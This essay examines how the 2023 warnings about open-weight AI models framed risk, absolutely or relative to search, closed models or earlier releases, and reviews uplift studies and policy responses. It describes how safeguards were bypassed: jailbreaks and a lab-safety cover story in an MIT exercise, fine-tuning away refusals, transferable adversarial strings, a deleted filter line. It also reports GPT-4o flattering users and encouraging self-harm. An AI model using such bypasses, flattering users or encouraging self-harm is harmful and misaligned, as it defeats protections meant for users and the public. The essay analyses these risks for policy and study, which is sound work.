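# Marginal risk and the 2023 warnings about open-weight AI models

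## Open weights and two ways of stating a risk

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, anyone can download, run and modify. Marginal risk is the risk that releasing such a model adds beyond a stated baseline. The baseline may be what people could already do with internet search, with a model that stays on its developer's servers, or with open-weight models already in circulation. Someone worried about misuse may be asking either of two questions, which can have very different answers: what could a person do with the model, or what could a person do with it that they could not have done anyway?

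### Weights, downloads and APIs

A language model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output through a long chain of arithmetic. NTIA, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, describes the weights as numbers that the model acquires by training on many examples and that determine its output. Training is the expensive step, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a set of files. Anyone with the files and the hardware can run the model without contacting the developer, and can train it further on new data for far less than the original cost. This further training, called fine-tuning, can adapt a model to legal drafting or a minority language, but it can also undo the training that made the model refuse dangerous requests.

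With a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's servers. Users reach it through a website, an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's own software send requests and receive answers. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as one whose user sees the input and output text but not the procedure in between, which may involve several models and further processing before and after. Someone with the weights can compute the full probability distribution over the model's possible outputs.

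The difference matters for safeguards, the measures that developers take against misuse. Some of a closed model's safeguards are separate from its weights, such as filters on requests and answers, customer identity checks and account bans. A developer can publish filters alongside open weights, but anyone running the model can trivially disable them, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

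Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through the API, and some publish training data and code as well as weights. People often call any downloadable model "open source", though most such releases include neither the training code nor the data. For misuse, the important distinction is between using a model through the developer's servers and having its files.

A developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem. Casper and colleagues illustrate it with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluation found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b,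 an open-weight model that people download from the hosting site Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

A hosting site can delete a model's page, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real barrier to casual misusers. Deletion doesn't affect existing copies, which their holders can upload elsewhere. The French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central server to shut down. Very large models are a little easier to control because they usually need rented data-centre hardware, so takedown requests can go to the hardware provider. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, but they add that one skilled team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified model for everyone else.

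Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, list five properties that set open models apart:

- Access is broader, because developers can hardly enforce any restriction on who obtains the weights.
- Customisation goes further, because users can alter the model itself and not merely the settings that an API exposes.
- Use can be local, so a hospital or a bank can run the model without sending its data to anyone.
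- There is no recall, because the developer cannot revoke copies that people already hold.
- Monitoring is weak, because the developer does not by default see what anyone does with the model.

These properties create both the benefits and the risks; the same privacy serves the hospital and someone misusing the model. Closed models have the opposite properties only partly. Users get round their refusals with cleverly worded prompts ("jailbreaks"), and researchers have removed safeguards through fine-tuning APIs. Kapoor and colleagues therefore caution against assuming that a closed release is intrinsically safer, and want analysts to examine how well its defences work.

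### Absolute and comparative claims

"This model helps people do X" is an absolute claim that links a model to a harm without saying what people could have done without it. Adding "more than Y does" makes the claim comparative, and it then has no definite meaning until the speaker names Y. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, make the same distinction between absolute risk, which is the total amount, and marginal risk, which is the difference from a baseline. They consider marginal risk easier to measure, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on context, which makes their absolute probability hard to estimate.

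Regulators outside AI use both ways of stating a risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight must not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. That limit is absolute, so it applies even if a rival's aircraft is worse. European transport regulation has a comparative rule, under which a new system must introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art.

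Three baselines matter most for open-weight models. The first is internet search, which represents what people could do without a modern AI model. The second is a closed model, which represents what they could do if the developer had kept the weights and offered access through an API. The third is the set of open-weight models already released, which can no longer be recalled. Kapoor and colleagues built their six-step framework for assessing misuse around such comparisons, and NTIA's definition of marginal risk covers all three. Analysts can use several baselines at once. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), from OpenAI, compares gpt-oss with both open and closed models.

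### The arithmetic of a small difference

In a hypothetical case, people attempt some harmful task. With internet search alone, 4% of attempts succeed. The success rate is 5% with a closed model and 6% with a new open-weight model.

The absolute figure for the open model is 6%. Its marginal figure is 2 percentage points over search, or 1 point over the closed model. If people already reach 6% with an older open-weight model, the marginal figure over that baseline is zero. All of these figures can be true at once, so a listener learns little from one quoted without its baseline.

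One could also say that the open model yields 50% more successes than search, but the same phrase would describe a rise from four in a million to six in a million. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) therefore recommends stating an increase in absolute terms. It gives the example that 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

The absolute risk from an open model does not depend on its margin over the alternative. Six in a hundred attempts with the open model succeed whether that margin is 2 points, 1 point or zero. The margin can even shrink while matters get worse. If the closed model improves until its users also succeed 6% of the time, the open model's margin over it falls to zero, but the open model's users still succeed as often as before. NTIA therefore warns that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute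 an unsafe open one.

The amount of harm also depends on how many people try and how bad each success is. The open model's 1-percentage-point margin over the closed model means one extra success a year at 100 attempts and 1,000 at 100,000 attempts. Where a single success would be a disaster, even a few attempts matter. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 40% at the closed model's rate and about 46% at the open model's.

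Release may also change the number of attempts. Write $N_0$ and $p_0$ for the number of attempts and the success rate under the baseline, and $N_1$ and $p_1$ for the same quantities after release. The extra successes are then

$$N_1p_1 - N_0p_0 = N_0(p_1 - p_0) + (N_1 - N_0)\,p_1.$$

Suppose 100 people attempt a harmful task with the closed model and 5% succeed, while 1,000 attempt it once the weights are public and 6% succeed. Successes rise from 5 to 60. Of the 55 extra successes, one comes from the higher success rate among the first 100 people, and 54 come from the 900 additional people. A study that measured only success rates would find the increase of one percentage point but miss the tenfold increase in attempts.

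The calculation assumes that the 900 newcomers would otherwise have done nothing. If they would have tried anyway using internet search, with a 4% success rate, they add 18 successes rather than 54. The added risk therefore depends heavily on what would-be misusers do without the model, which a test of the model cannot establish. Broad access and the absence of account bans increase the number of attempts, while the need for hardware and skill limits it. Williams and colleagues raise a related point about developers who relax their safeguards because a rival's are weak. They argue that total risk stays level only if it does not grow with the number of users, and they think it probably does grow for harms such as damage to users' mental health.

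### What would count against each claim

An absolute claim is false if people who have the model cannot do the task, or if they succeed much less often than the claim implies. Testing it does not require a comparison group, but it does require testing the model as users could modify it. Users can fine-tune away refusals, so showing that an open-weight model declines a request on the day of release is weak evidence against the claim. Tse and colleagues want developers to assess the most that a well-resourced user could extract from the weights. The availability of the same instructions in a library does not refute an absolute claim.

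That observation does bear on a comparative claim, which an uplift study can test directly. Researchers give one group the model and another only the baseline, usually the internet, and compare how the groups perform. Uplift is the measured improvement. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word presupposes a gain, and people with AI may do no better than those without it. If the groups perform equally well, and the study is precise enough to rule out the difference in dispute, the result refutes the comparative claim for that task, baseline and set of participants.

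Small differences in success rates are hard to measure. By the usual statistical conventions (5% significance, 80% power), telling a 6% success rate from a 4% one takes roughly 1,900 people in each group, and telling 6% from 5% takes roughly 8,200. With 50 in each group, the expected result in the invented case is three successes against two, a gap that chance often produces. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, therefore recommends that researchers state what their experiment had the power to detect. It also describes a problem with the internet baseline. Search engines now include AI, and participants in the control group may consult a chatbot after hours. If the AI helps them, the measured difference will be too small.

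The choice of task can also hide a difference. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports that its prototype laboratory task had low resolving power, and suggests using time limits, missing reagents or mislabelled samples to create obstacles that people without AI would struggle to diagnose. The paper also argues that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies, and favours a detailed account of where AI helped or misled people. A regulator can learn more from such an account than from a single number, but the account is poorly suited to refuting a claim about 1 or 2 points.

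The question of added risk stays open when a warning never measured a baseline, or when a study found no significant difference but could not have detected the one at issue. Kapoor and colleagues write that an incomplete assessment does not make an earlier misuse study flawed, but does mean that the study on its own fails to show added risk. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), in turn, cautions against reading the lack of widespread catastrophic misuse so far as evidence of safety. That is too strong as a general rule, because the absence of an event is some evidence wherever observers would probably have noticed it. With open weights, however, they often would not notice, because the developer cannot see how people use the model, and quiet misuse would leave the same record as no misuse.

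Changing the question neither refutes a claim nor shows that it is unproven. Suppose one person says that 6% of attempts succeed with the open model, and another replies that 4% succeed with search. The reply may be correct, but it does not contradict the first statement. It changes the question from what the model makes possible to what its release adds. A regulator deciding whether to restrict a model needs this comparison, because withholding the model can prevent at most the harm that its release would have added. A hospital or police force preparing for the attempts that will succeed needs to know the total.

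## The warnings of 2023 and what each one claimed

In February 2023 Meta released a family of language models called LLaMA, giving the weights only to researchers whose applications it had approved. On 3 March, a week after the company began taking requests, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through online AI communities, according to The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* (2023). Over the next eight months a series of people warned about what others could do with public weights. Several of these warnings made comparative rather than absolute claims from the start.

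### Spam, phishing and "more crazies"

"Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts," the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish tweeted after LLaMA leaked, as The Verge reported. Ladish named a harm and an existing model but mentioned no alternative to the model. He did implicitly compare the future with the past, since "get ready" predicts more spam than before. The prediction was wrong if spam didn't increase, but an increase alone wouldn't show that LLaMA had caused it. ChatGPT, OpenAI's closed chatbot, had been open to the public for three months and could also write scam emails, so someone would have to trace the messages to LLaMA.

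Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google that spring to speak freely about the technology's dangers. In late May, after a lecture in Cambridge, he said that open source "enables more crazies to do crazy things" with AI, Tech Monitor reported. He was vaguer than Ladish about the harm but clearer about the alternative. He thought that if the technology was going to be dangerous, it might be better for a few big companies in several countries to develop it and learn to control it, so his baseline was closed models. His worry, as the word "more" shows, was about how many people would attempt misuse. Evidence against his claim would show that public weights attract few misusers whom a closed model would have kept out.

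Hinton made a harsher remark the following year, when he compared the publication of large models to the sale of "nuclear weapons at Radio Shack" (an American chain of electronics shops). Balakrishnan and McIntyre (2024) reported it on 9 February 2024 in *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says in call to ban open-source models*. This remark is much closer to an absolute warning than what he said in Cambridge.

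### The senators' letter to Meta

On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They were the chair and the senior minority member of the US Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. The harms they listed were mostly familiar crimes and abuses: spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment. They did not mention pandemics or weapons.

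The letter makes at least three comparisons. It describes the leak as "a significant increase in the sophistication" of the models available to the public, which makes earlier public models the baseline. It argues that developers can update and control centralised models more effectively than open ones, "at least at this stage". It also reports that LLaMA writes a note pretending to be someone's son and asking for money, while ChatGPT refuses the same request.

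That example shows a difference in refusals but is little evidence of harm. Anyone who can write a short letter can write that one, so a fraudster would mainly gain the ability to produce more letters, and the senators did not estimate how many more. The difference arose because Meta, by the senators' own account, had done little to restrict what LLaMA would answer, not because the weights were open. Meta could have trained the model to refuse, though users could then have trained the refusals away.

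The senators also weakened their contrast by listing what people had already done with ChatGPT, including malware, phishing campaigns and financial fraud. Since people were already misusing a closed model, the added risk of an open one was smaller than the whole list of harms. In their evidence from image generators, the senators wrote that pornographic deepfakes of real people feature women 96% of the time, but the headline in their footnote gives 96% as the share of deepfake videos that are pornographic.

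Evidence that earlier public models were about as capable as LLaMA, or that ChatGPT wrote the same notes after a slight rewording, would have weakened the letter's comparisons. It would not have answered the senators' main complaint, that Meta had released the model without any meaningful assessment of the risk. They asked Meta to say by 15 June what assessments it had made, how many researchers it had approved and whether it had considered offering an API instead. They conceded that the full scope of possible abuse "remains to be seen", praised open-source software at some length and did not ask for a ban.

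### One hour with chatbots at MIT

The same month, a different kind of warning came from a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described an exercise in which people without scientific training asked chatbots for help in causing a pandemic. ("Dual-use" means usable for both benefit and harm.) Students and instructors formed three groups of three or four, excluding anyone with graduate-level training in science. Each group had one hour and one computer to question GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several other chatbots. Most of the models were closed, but some were open-source.

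At the end, the groups reported that the chatbots had suggested candidate agents and outlined how someone might obtain them. Two groups used known jailbreaks to get past occasional refusals. The third phrased its questions as concern about laboratory accidents and met no refusals. Soice and colleagues concluded from these reports that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible".

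The rest of the sentence makes the claim conditional, to take effect as soon as scientists credibly identify such agents. According to the paper, chatbots could not yet reliably guide non-experts through causing a pandemic, more because of gaps in public knowledge about which agents would work than because of any limit of the models. The headline claim was therefore about a later time, and it depended on biology as well as on AI.

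No group worked with search engines alone. Participants could also search the web on their own phones and laptops, so the exercise cannot show how much further the chatbots took beginners than search would have. Soice and colleagues call it a qualitative classroom exercise, without replicated prompts or detailed records. It shows that some chatbots in 2023 would discuss the subject with beginners. Nobody attempted any practical work. The claim would fail if non-experts with chatbots did no better than non-experts with search, or if neither group could carry out the laboratory work.

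The study is an awkward fit as a warning about open weights, because most of the models were closed and the safeguards that failed belonged to their developers. If a polite cover story is enough to get an answer from a closed model, an uncensored open model adds less risk. The recommendations from Soice and colleagues are consistent with this, since none is a ban on open weights. They asked for outside evaluation of new models larger than GPT-3, for developers to remove the most dangerous publications from training data, and for better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

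*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, another June 2023 paper, directly compares a world without language models, where most individuals cannot access biological agents, with one where existing capabilities are "accessible to a larger number of individuals". This is a claim about added risk relative to the status quo, but the paper reports no experiment that measures the difference.

### Future models and present policy

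In September a group of 22 researchers, most of them at universities and policy institutes, published the fullest argument of the year for withholding some weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argued that for some models likely to appear in the near future, open release "may pose sufficiently extreme risks to outweigh the benefits". A foundation model is a general model that others can adapt to many tasks, and a "highly capable" one can perform a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a human or better. "Extreme" risks meant significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society. The main examples were biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

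The paper says that existing abilities arguably did not pass the critical threshold for the most extreme risks. A footnote, which a reader quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Propaganda or Science*, says in part, "we do not claim that existing models are already too risky". The footnote also disclaims any prediction of how risky the next generation would be. The main text, however, calls it prudent to assume that the next generation could be capable enough to make specific extreme risks real. The two passages can be reconciled, since a precaution is not a forecast, but someone who read only the footnote would get a different idea of how soon the danger was due than someone who read only the main text.

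Seger and colleagues explicitly use "structured access" through something like an API as their baseline. They argue that open release carries more risk because users can escape filters and oversight. For example, deleting a single line of code removed the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. To show how cheap misuse could be, they estimate that answering a 750-word prompt with Meta's Llama 2 70B costs between 0.2 and 6 cents, compared with $1.7 million to $3.4 million for training the model.

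One of their arguments complicates any later calculation of marginal risk. Researchers had used the weights of open models to generate strings of characters that, when added to a harmful request, make a model comply. The strings also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, which were closed. An open release can therefore weaken the closed models that analysts compare it with. An analyst who compares them afterwards will find a smaller margin, partly because of the release itself.

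Drawing on earlier work by Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, Seger and colleagues also list five factors that decide whether a publication helps attackers more than defenders. One is "counterfactual possession", or how likely an attacker would be to get the knowledge anyway. The more likely that is, the less difference publication makes. Critics would soon accuse this literature of ignoring this question. The other factors are how well each side can absorb and apply the knowledge, how many extra people will work on defences, whether good fixes exist, and how hard it is to spread them. Publishing software tends to favour defenders on these factors, since attackers often find flaws unaided and patches are quick to write and distribute. The paper tentatively concludes that publishing AI models helps attackers more, but it does not estimate counterfactual possession for any particular model and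 harm.

The claim that some future models may be too dangerous to release is hard to refute. Strong evidence against it would be a highly capable model whose publication added little to what people could do through an API, or whose benefits clearly exceeded the added harm. A handful of harmless releases would not be enough, and even strong evidence from one model would leave open the possibility that a later one could be too dangerous. The claim therefore works better as a reason to assess each release, as the paper recommends, than as a testable prediction. The paper also proposes staged release and government oversight when the stakes are high enough, and allows that a model withheld at first might become safe to publish once society is better prepared.

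Holly Elmore, who organised a demonstration at Meta's San Francisco office for 29 September, called the company's models "fundamentally unsafe". In *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, Elmore (2023) explained that anyone can remove the safety measures when the weights are public. The protesters demanded that Meta stop releasing weights, in a notice carried in insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023). IEEE Spectrum reported on the protest the following week in *Protesters Decry Meta's "Irreversible Proliferation" of AI*.

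Elmore used "unsafe" to describe how the models were built and released, and the claim was sound as a statement about safeguards. It implies harm only if a model without safeguards can do something dangerous. The call to protest named no such ability in Meta's existing models and attributed the danger mainly to the "even more advanced models" to come.

Commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation*, one reader pointed out that Meta also published base models, which have no safety training to remove. Another thought it unclear that the releases made anyone less safe, because Meta's public models trailed the leading closed ones. This objection compares open models with closed ones, and it weakens if Meta catches up.

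### Llama 2 with and without its refusals

In October, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) reported an experiment that tested open weights directly, in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access…?* They recruited 17 people in and around Boston whose knowledge of biology ranged from none to graduate study. None did research on viruses. The researchers asked them to play a would-be bioterrorist who states his intentions openly, and to find out how to obtain a particular virus. The team chose a virus it judged unlikely to cause a severe pandemic today.

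Each participant typed questions into two versions of Llama 2 70B, at the time the largest language model with public weights. The "Base" version was Meta's own chat model, with its refusals intact. Outside developers had fine-tuned a copy to answer anything, and the team trained that copy further on virology papers to make the "Spicy" version. Participants had one to three hours and could search the web for papers and other material that the models could not supply.

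The base model almost always refused openly malicious requests, and the uncensored copy almost always tried to help. The team then scored the conversations against a private checklist of the information needed. Nobody obtained all of it, though one participant came very close, and all but one found the uncensored copy much more helpful. Participants lost considerable time to its false statements and invented references. Where they got stuck, the researchers asked the uncensored copy the right question and found that it could answer. In the researchers' own tests, it could guide a user along the easiest route in 30 minutes if the user could recognise and ignore the wrong answers, which a beginner would probably find hard.

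The obvious gap is that nobody in the study worked with search alone. The study did include a comparison, however. Gopal and colleagues used the base model's refusals to represent a future model with near-perfect safeguards, and the uncensored copy to represent the same model after release. That approximates the closed-model baseline for a developer whose safeguards work, but real safeguards in 2023 did not work that well. Gopal and colleagues note that the base model had the same knowledge and that users could get it with some effort by jailbreaking the model. One participant did so by posing as a vaccine researcher.

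Part of the result was also certain in advance, since one version was trained to refuse and the other to comply. The informative question was how much useful content the refusals withheld, and the evidence on that was mixed. Every participant used both versions and the web, and could use an answer from one source in a question to another, so the study cannot show how much each source contributed.

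The evidence on cost is stronger. The uncensored copy cost about $200 to make, while renting the computers to train the original would have cost an individual roughly $3 million to $6 million. Additional training on virology papers cost another $20 and brought no appreciable improvement.

Gopal and colleagues concluded from these results that releasing the weights of future, more capable models "will trigger the proliferation of capabilities sufficient to acquire pandemic agents". They wrote that current models had arguably not crossed the threshold where open access does more harm than good, but that future models would. They proposed that developers who release weights, or fail to keep them secure, should be liable for catastrophes above a set threshold and carry insurance against them, much as owners of nuclear plants do.

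The paper's first version, *Will releasing the weights of large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, was announced on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its abstract used the phrase "advanced foundation models" where the revision has "future, more capable" ones, and its title also lacked the word "future". A reader could count Llama 2 as an advanced model and take the warning to be about current models. A co-author wrote on the forum that the team had not made the distinction between current and future models clear enough and was revising the paper.

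### "What do LLMs add compared to Google?"

A reader asked that question under the forum announcement. The paper acknowledged that publications and websites contained enough information to map several feasible routes. The reader did not see a new danger in a chatbot that repeats public information, mixes in errors, and needs an expert to tell the two apart.

*Propaganda or Science*, by the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2023), turned the objection into two tests for a warning. The "Principle of Substitution" requires evidence that language models provide information people cannot easily get elsewhere. The "Blocker Principle" requires evidence that missing information is what stops people from making biological weapons. If the obstacle is materials or equipment, even a model that teaches perfectly changes little. 1a3orn compares this with atomic bombs, where refined uranium is probably a greater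 obstacle than knowledge of physics.

1a3orn then followed up every citation on biological risk in Seger and colleagues' paper. For instance, the paper cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4 to show that the model could re-engineer known harmful compounds. The report says those compounds were publicly available online, and 1a3orn takes this as evidence, if anything, that GPT-4 was no threat compared with the internet. Both readings are fair, because the test supports the absolute claim that GPT-4 could do the task but not the claim that it made a difference.

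The essay's strongest opposing evidence came from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. After its biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours testing its models, Anthropic concluded that models without safeguards could speed up biological misuse "relative to solely having internet access". It thought the effect was probably small at the time and expected the risk to become real in two to three years. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told Congress that some steps require knowledge that "cannot be found on Google or in textbooks", and that current systems filled in some of these steps "incompletely and unreliably". So at least one prominent warning in 2023 specified a baseline of internet search, the direction of the effect and when the risk was expected to become real. But Anthropic did not publish the data, and 1a3orn complained that outsiders could not tell what "small" meant or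 whether anyone had spent 150 hours looking for the same knowledge online.

Gopal and colleagues answered the public-information objection in the revised paper. They argued that a language model spares a non-expert the work of finding, combining and understanding information, without claiming that the information was otherwise unattainable. They said this is why people routinely ask chatbots things they could look up. "Ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior," they wrote. Like Hinton's remark, a co-author's comment on the forum concerned the number of attempts. The co-author argued that someone who learns from a couple of hours' conversation that biology is a feasible way to cause mass harm is more likely to try.

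The same co-author was "quite uncertain" whether Llama 2 was more useful than Google, since it helped with planning but also misled people. The co-author pointed to a controlled study then under way at RAND, an American research institute. Another member of the team accepted that a search-only control would have made the experiment much more rigorous, and that the experiment did not show that current open models significantly raised the risk from non-experts. The team had considered such a control beforehand and decided against it. The team stood by its claim about future models.

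People on the forum argued about whether a tutor can replace experience, using the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example. In 1995 the cult released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway. It had money, time and staff, and hoped to kill thousands, but it killed 13 because the gas was impure and the cult had trouble dispersing it. One participant concluded that published instructions are hard to use, so anything that made them easier to use would be dangerous. The original objector concluded that no list of instructions supplies practical skill, which even scrambling eggs requires. The case fits both views because Aum never had a patient expert to consult. Settling the question would require comparing people who work in a laboratory with a model's help to people who work without it.

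In the LessWrong discussion of *Propaganda or Science*, the blogger 1a3orn also conceded that the essay should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models in Seger and colleagues' paper. 1a3orn added, however, that the paper's claims about the world concern models that may be indefinitely far off, while its policy recommendations are for the near future. That description fits much of the year's writing. This is not necessarily a fault, since a government that waits for proof of harm from an irreversible release has waited too long. But it means that no experiment on a 2023 model could show such warnings to be wrong.

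By 2 November, freedomandutility (2023) had shared the essay in *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* and asked for better-designed experiments on future models, possibly run by the British and American AI safety institutes.

### The claims side by side

| Warning in 2023 | Words of the claim | Harm named | Baseline | Models meant | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
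| Ladish, March (The Verge) | "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts" | Spam, phishing | None stated; implies more than before | Existing | No rise in such messages, or none traceable to LLaMA |
| Hinton, May (Tech Monitor) | "more crazies to do crazy things" | Unspecified misuse | A few companies keeping control | Existing and later | Public weights attract few misusers whom closed models would have kept out |
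| Blumenthal and Hawley, June (US Senate) | "a significant increase in the sophistication" | Fraud, malware, harassment and similar | Earlier public models; ChatGPT | Existing | Earlier public models as capable, or ChatGPT as easy to misuse |
| Soice and colleagues, June | "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible" | Pandemics | None measured | Later, once scientists identify such agents | Non-experts do no better with chatbots than with search, or fail at the practical work |
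| Anthropic, mid-2023 (1a3orn) | "relative to solely having internet access" | Biological misuse | Internet access | Small effect then, larger in two to three years | No gain over the internet by 2025 or 2026 |
| Seger and colleagues, September | "may pose sufficiently extreme risks to outweigh the benefits" | Weapons, attacks on infrastructure | Access through an API | Some near-future models | Release of such models adds little over an API, or the benefits are larger |
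| Elmore, September | "fundamentally unsafe" | None specified | None stated | Existing, with more concern about later ones | Safeguards that users cannot remove, or models harmless without them |
| Gopal and colleagues, October | "capabilities sufficient to acquire pandemic agents" | Pandemics, other biological weapons | The same model with refusals intact | Later | Non-experts with capable uncensored models still cannot obtain such agents |

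On this evidence, the description of the 2023 warnings as absolute is about half right. Ladish and Elmore did not state an alternative for comparison, and Soice and colleagues did not measure one. Hinton, the senators, Seger and colleagues, and Gopal and colleagues all had a closed or safeguarded model in mind as the alternative, and the senators also considered earlier public models. Most of these warnings lacked a measured comparison with internet search, though Anthropic claimed to have one and kept the details private.

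The table also shows that warnings about models that already existed mostly concerned fraud, harassment and similar abuse, while warnings about mass death concerned later models and only sometimes gave a date. Showing that Llama 2 was no better than a search engine for biology therefore answers a claim that hardly anyone on this list made explicitly, although the first version of Gopal and colleagues' abstract suggested it. Kapoor and colleagues soon graded some of these papers on how completely they had argued for added risk.

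### Executive Order 14110

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. It directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of NTIA, to consult industry, academics, civil society and others about the benefits and risks of making the weights of powerful models widely available. The Secretary then had to report to the president within 270 days, with policy recommendations. The order did not ban open weights or require a licence for them. It cited substantial benefits to innovation and substantial security risks, such as the removal of safeguards.

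The request covered "dual-use foundation models", which the order defined as large general models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A model could qualify even if its developer released it with safeguards, which is in effect the point that Elmore, and Gopal and colleagues, had made. One example in the definition was a model that substantially lowers the barrier for non-experts to make or acquire biological weapons. The order did not specify a baseline for measuring that reduction.

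Some supporters of open models feared a ban. In the LessWrong discussion of *Propaganda or Science*, one commenter saw the requested report and the order's demand that companies disclose how they protect their weights as the kind of steps a government takes when it is considering a ban. The commenter thought it quite possible that open models more capable than GPT-4 would be illegal within two years. The order did not settle whether to ban open models, and it left NTIA to decide what the risks of open weights should be measured against.

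## How researchers defined marginal risk, September 2023 to February 2024

On 21 September 2023, eight days before the protest at Meta's San Francisco office, researchers from Princeton and Stanford held an online workshop on releasing open models responsibly. Klyman (2023) reports in *Recap of the Workshop on Responsible and Open Foundation Models* that the Stanford professor Daniel Ho reviewed proposals to register or license AI models. Ho wanted people to ask whether regulation was necessary "given the marginal risk of foundation models relative to the counterfactual". He added that an "even sharper version" of the question was whether open models needed any unique regulation.

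Ho's two questions imply different counterfactuals, or assumptions about what would happen otherwise. Someone deciding whether to regulate AI models at all compares a world with them to a world without them, while someone deciding whether open models need special rules compares open models with closed ones.

Another speaker, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, studied attacks that evade safety filters and saw no guarantee that closed models were more secure than open ones. That month, Seger and colleagues cited the same kind of attack as an argument against open weights, because researchers had used open models to develop the attacks. Both points are sound, but Kolter's suggests that closed models are a less secure baseline, which would make the added risk of an open model smaller.

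On the day of the workshop, its organisers, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, wrote in *Is the future of AI open or closed?* that open models "have a place in this mix" and that a closed path could concentrate power to a degree unprecedented in capitalism. They acknowledged that open models might be easier to misuse.

### The policy brief of December 2023

On 13 December 2023, six weeks after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the four organisers and six colleagues formally set out the question in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor et al., 2023). They called marginal risk "the critical question" and named two baselines: closed models, and existing technologies such as search engines. They did not list open models already in circulation as a separate baseline.

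They then went through the misuse vectors, the routes to harm that people had warned about, and argued that for most of them AI did not remove the main obstacle. Propagandists find it harder to spread disinformation than to write it. Facts about dangerous pathogens were already on Wikipedia and in a National Academies report, and an attacker would still need laboratory skill and equipment. These arguments are close to the two tests that the blogger 1a3orn had proposed that autumn: whether the information is available elsewhere, and whether a lack of information is the real obstacle.

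The researchers argued that the text of a targeted phishing email is usually benign and that the damage comes from the malware sent with it. Mail filters, browsers and operating systems already block much of that malware, whoever wrote the email. This argument is good for emails that carry malware but poor for the example in the senators' letter, where LLaMA wrote a note from a supposed son asking for money, because that kind of fraud relies on the text alone.

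Bommasani and colleagues treated sexual images as an exception. They wrote that open image generators "appear to present unique risks" of producing fake intimate images of real people and child sexual abuse material, and that safeguards on closed models worked relatively better here. They also noted that some proposals would have required a licence for models trained with very large amounts of computing power, but the image generators that people were misusing had needed far less.

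The brief includes the caveat that limited evidence "does not mean that open foundation models pose no risk". In a post on AI Snake Oil that week, *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, the group more bluntly described the evidence for several risks, including biological and cyber risks, as "overstated". That word suggests that the risk is smaller than people think. The arguments in the brief support the weaker claim that the evidence is limited, which leaves the size of the risk open.

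*Science* published a three-page version, *Considerations for governing open foundation models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), on 11 October 2024. The paper mostly discusses policies that could burden open developers more than closed ones, such as liability for what users do with a model. AcaWiki's summary indicates that the conclusion on risk had not changed in ten months, with limited evidence overall and sexual imagery as the documented exception.

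### Twenty-five authors and the question of consensus

The fuller treatment, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, by Kapoor and colleagues, appeared on 27 February 2024. Its 25 authors came from 16 organisations and included nine of the brief's ten authors and eight of the workshop's speakers, among them Ho. Fourteen gave only a university or the Institute for Advanced Study as their affiliation. The others included Joelle Pineau of Meta, which had released Llama 2; Peter Cihon of GitHub, which hosts open-source code; and Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Two more were from EleutherAI, and others were from Mozilla AI and the Open Source Initiative. All 25 signed in a personal capacity.

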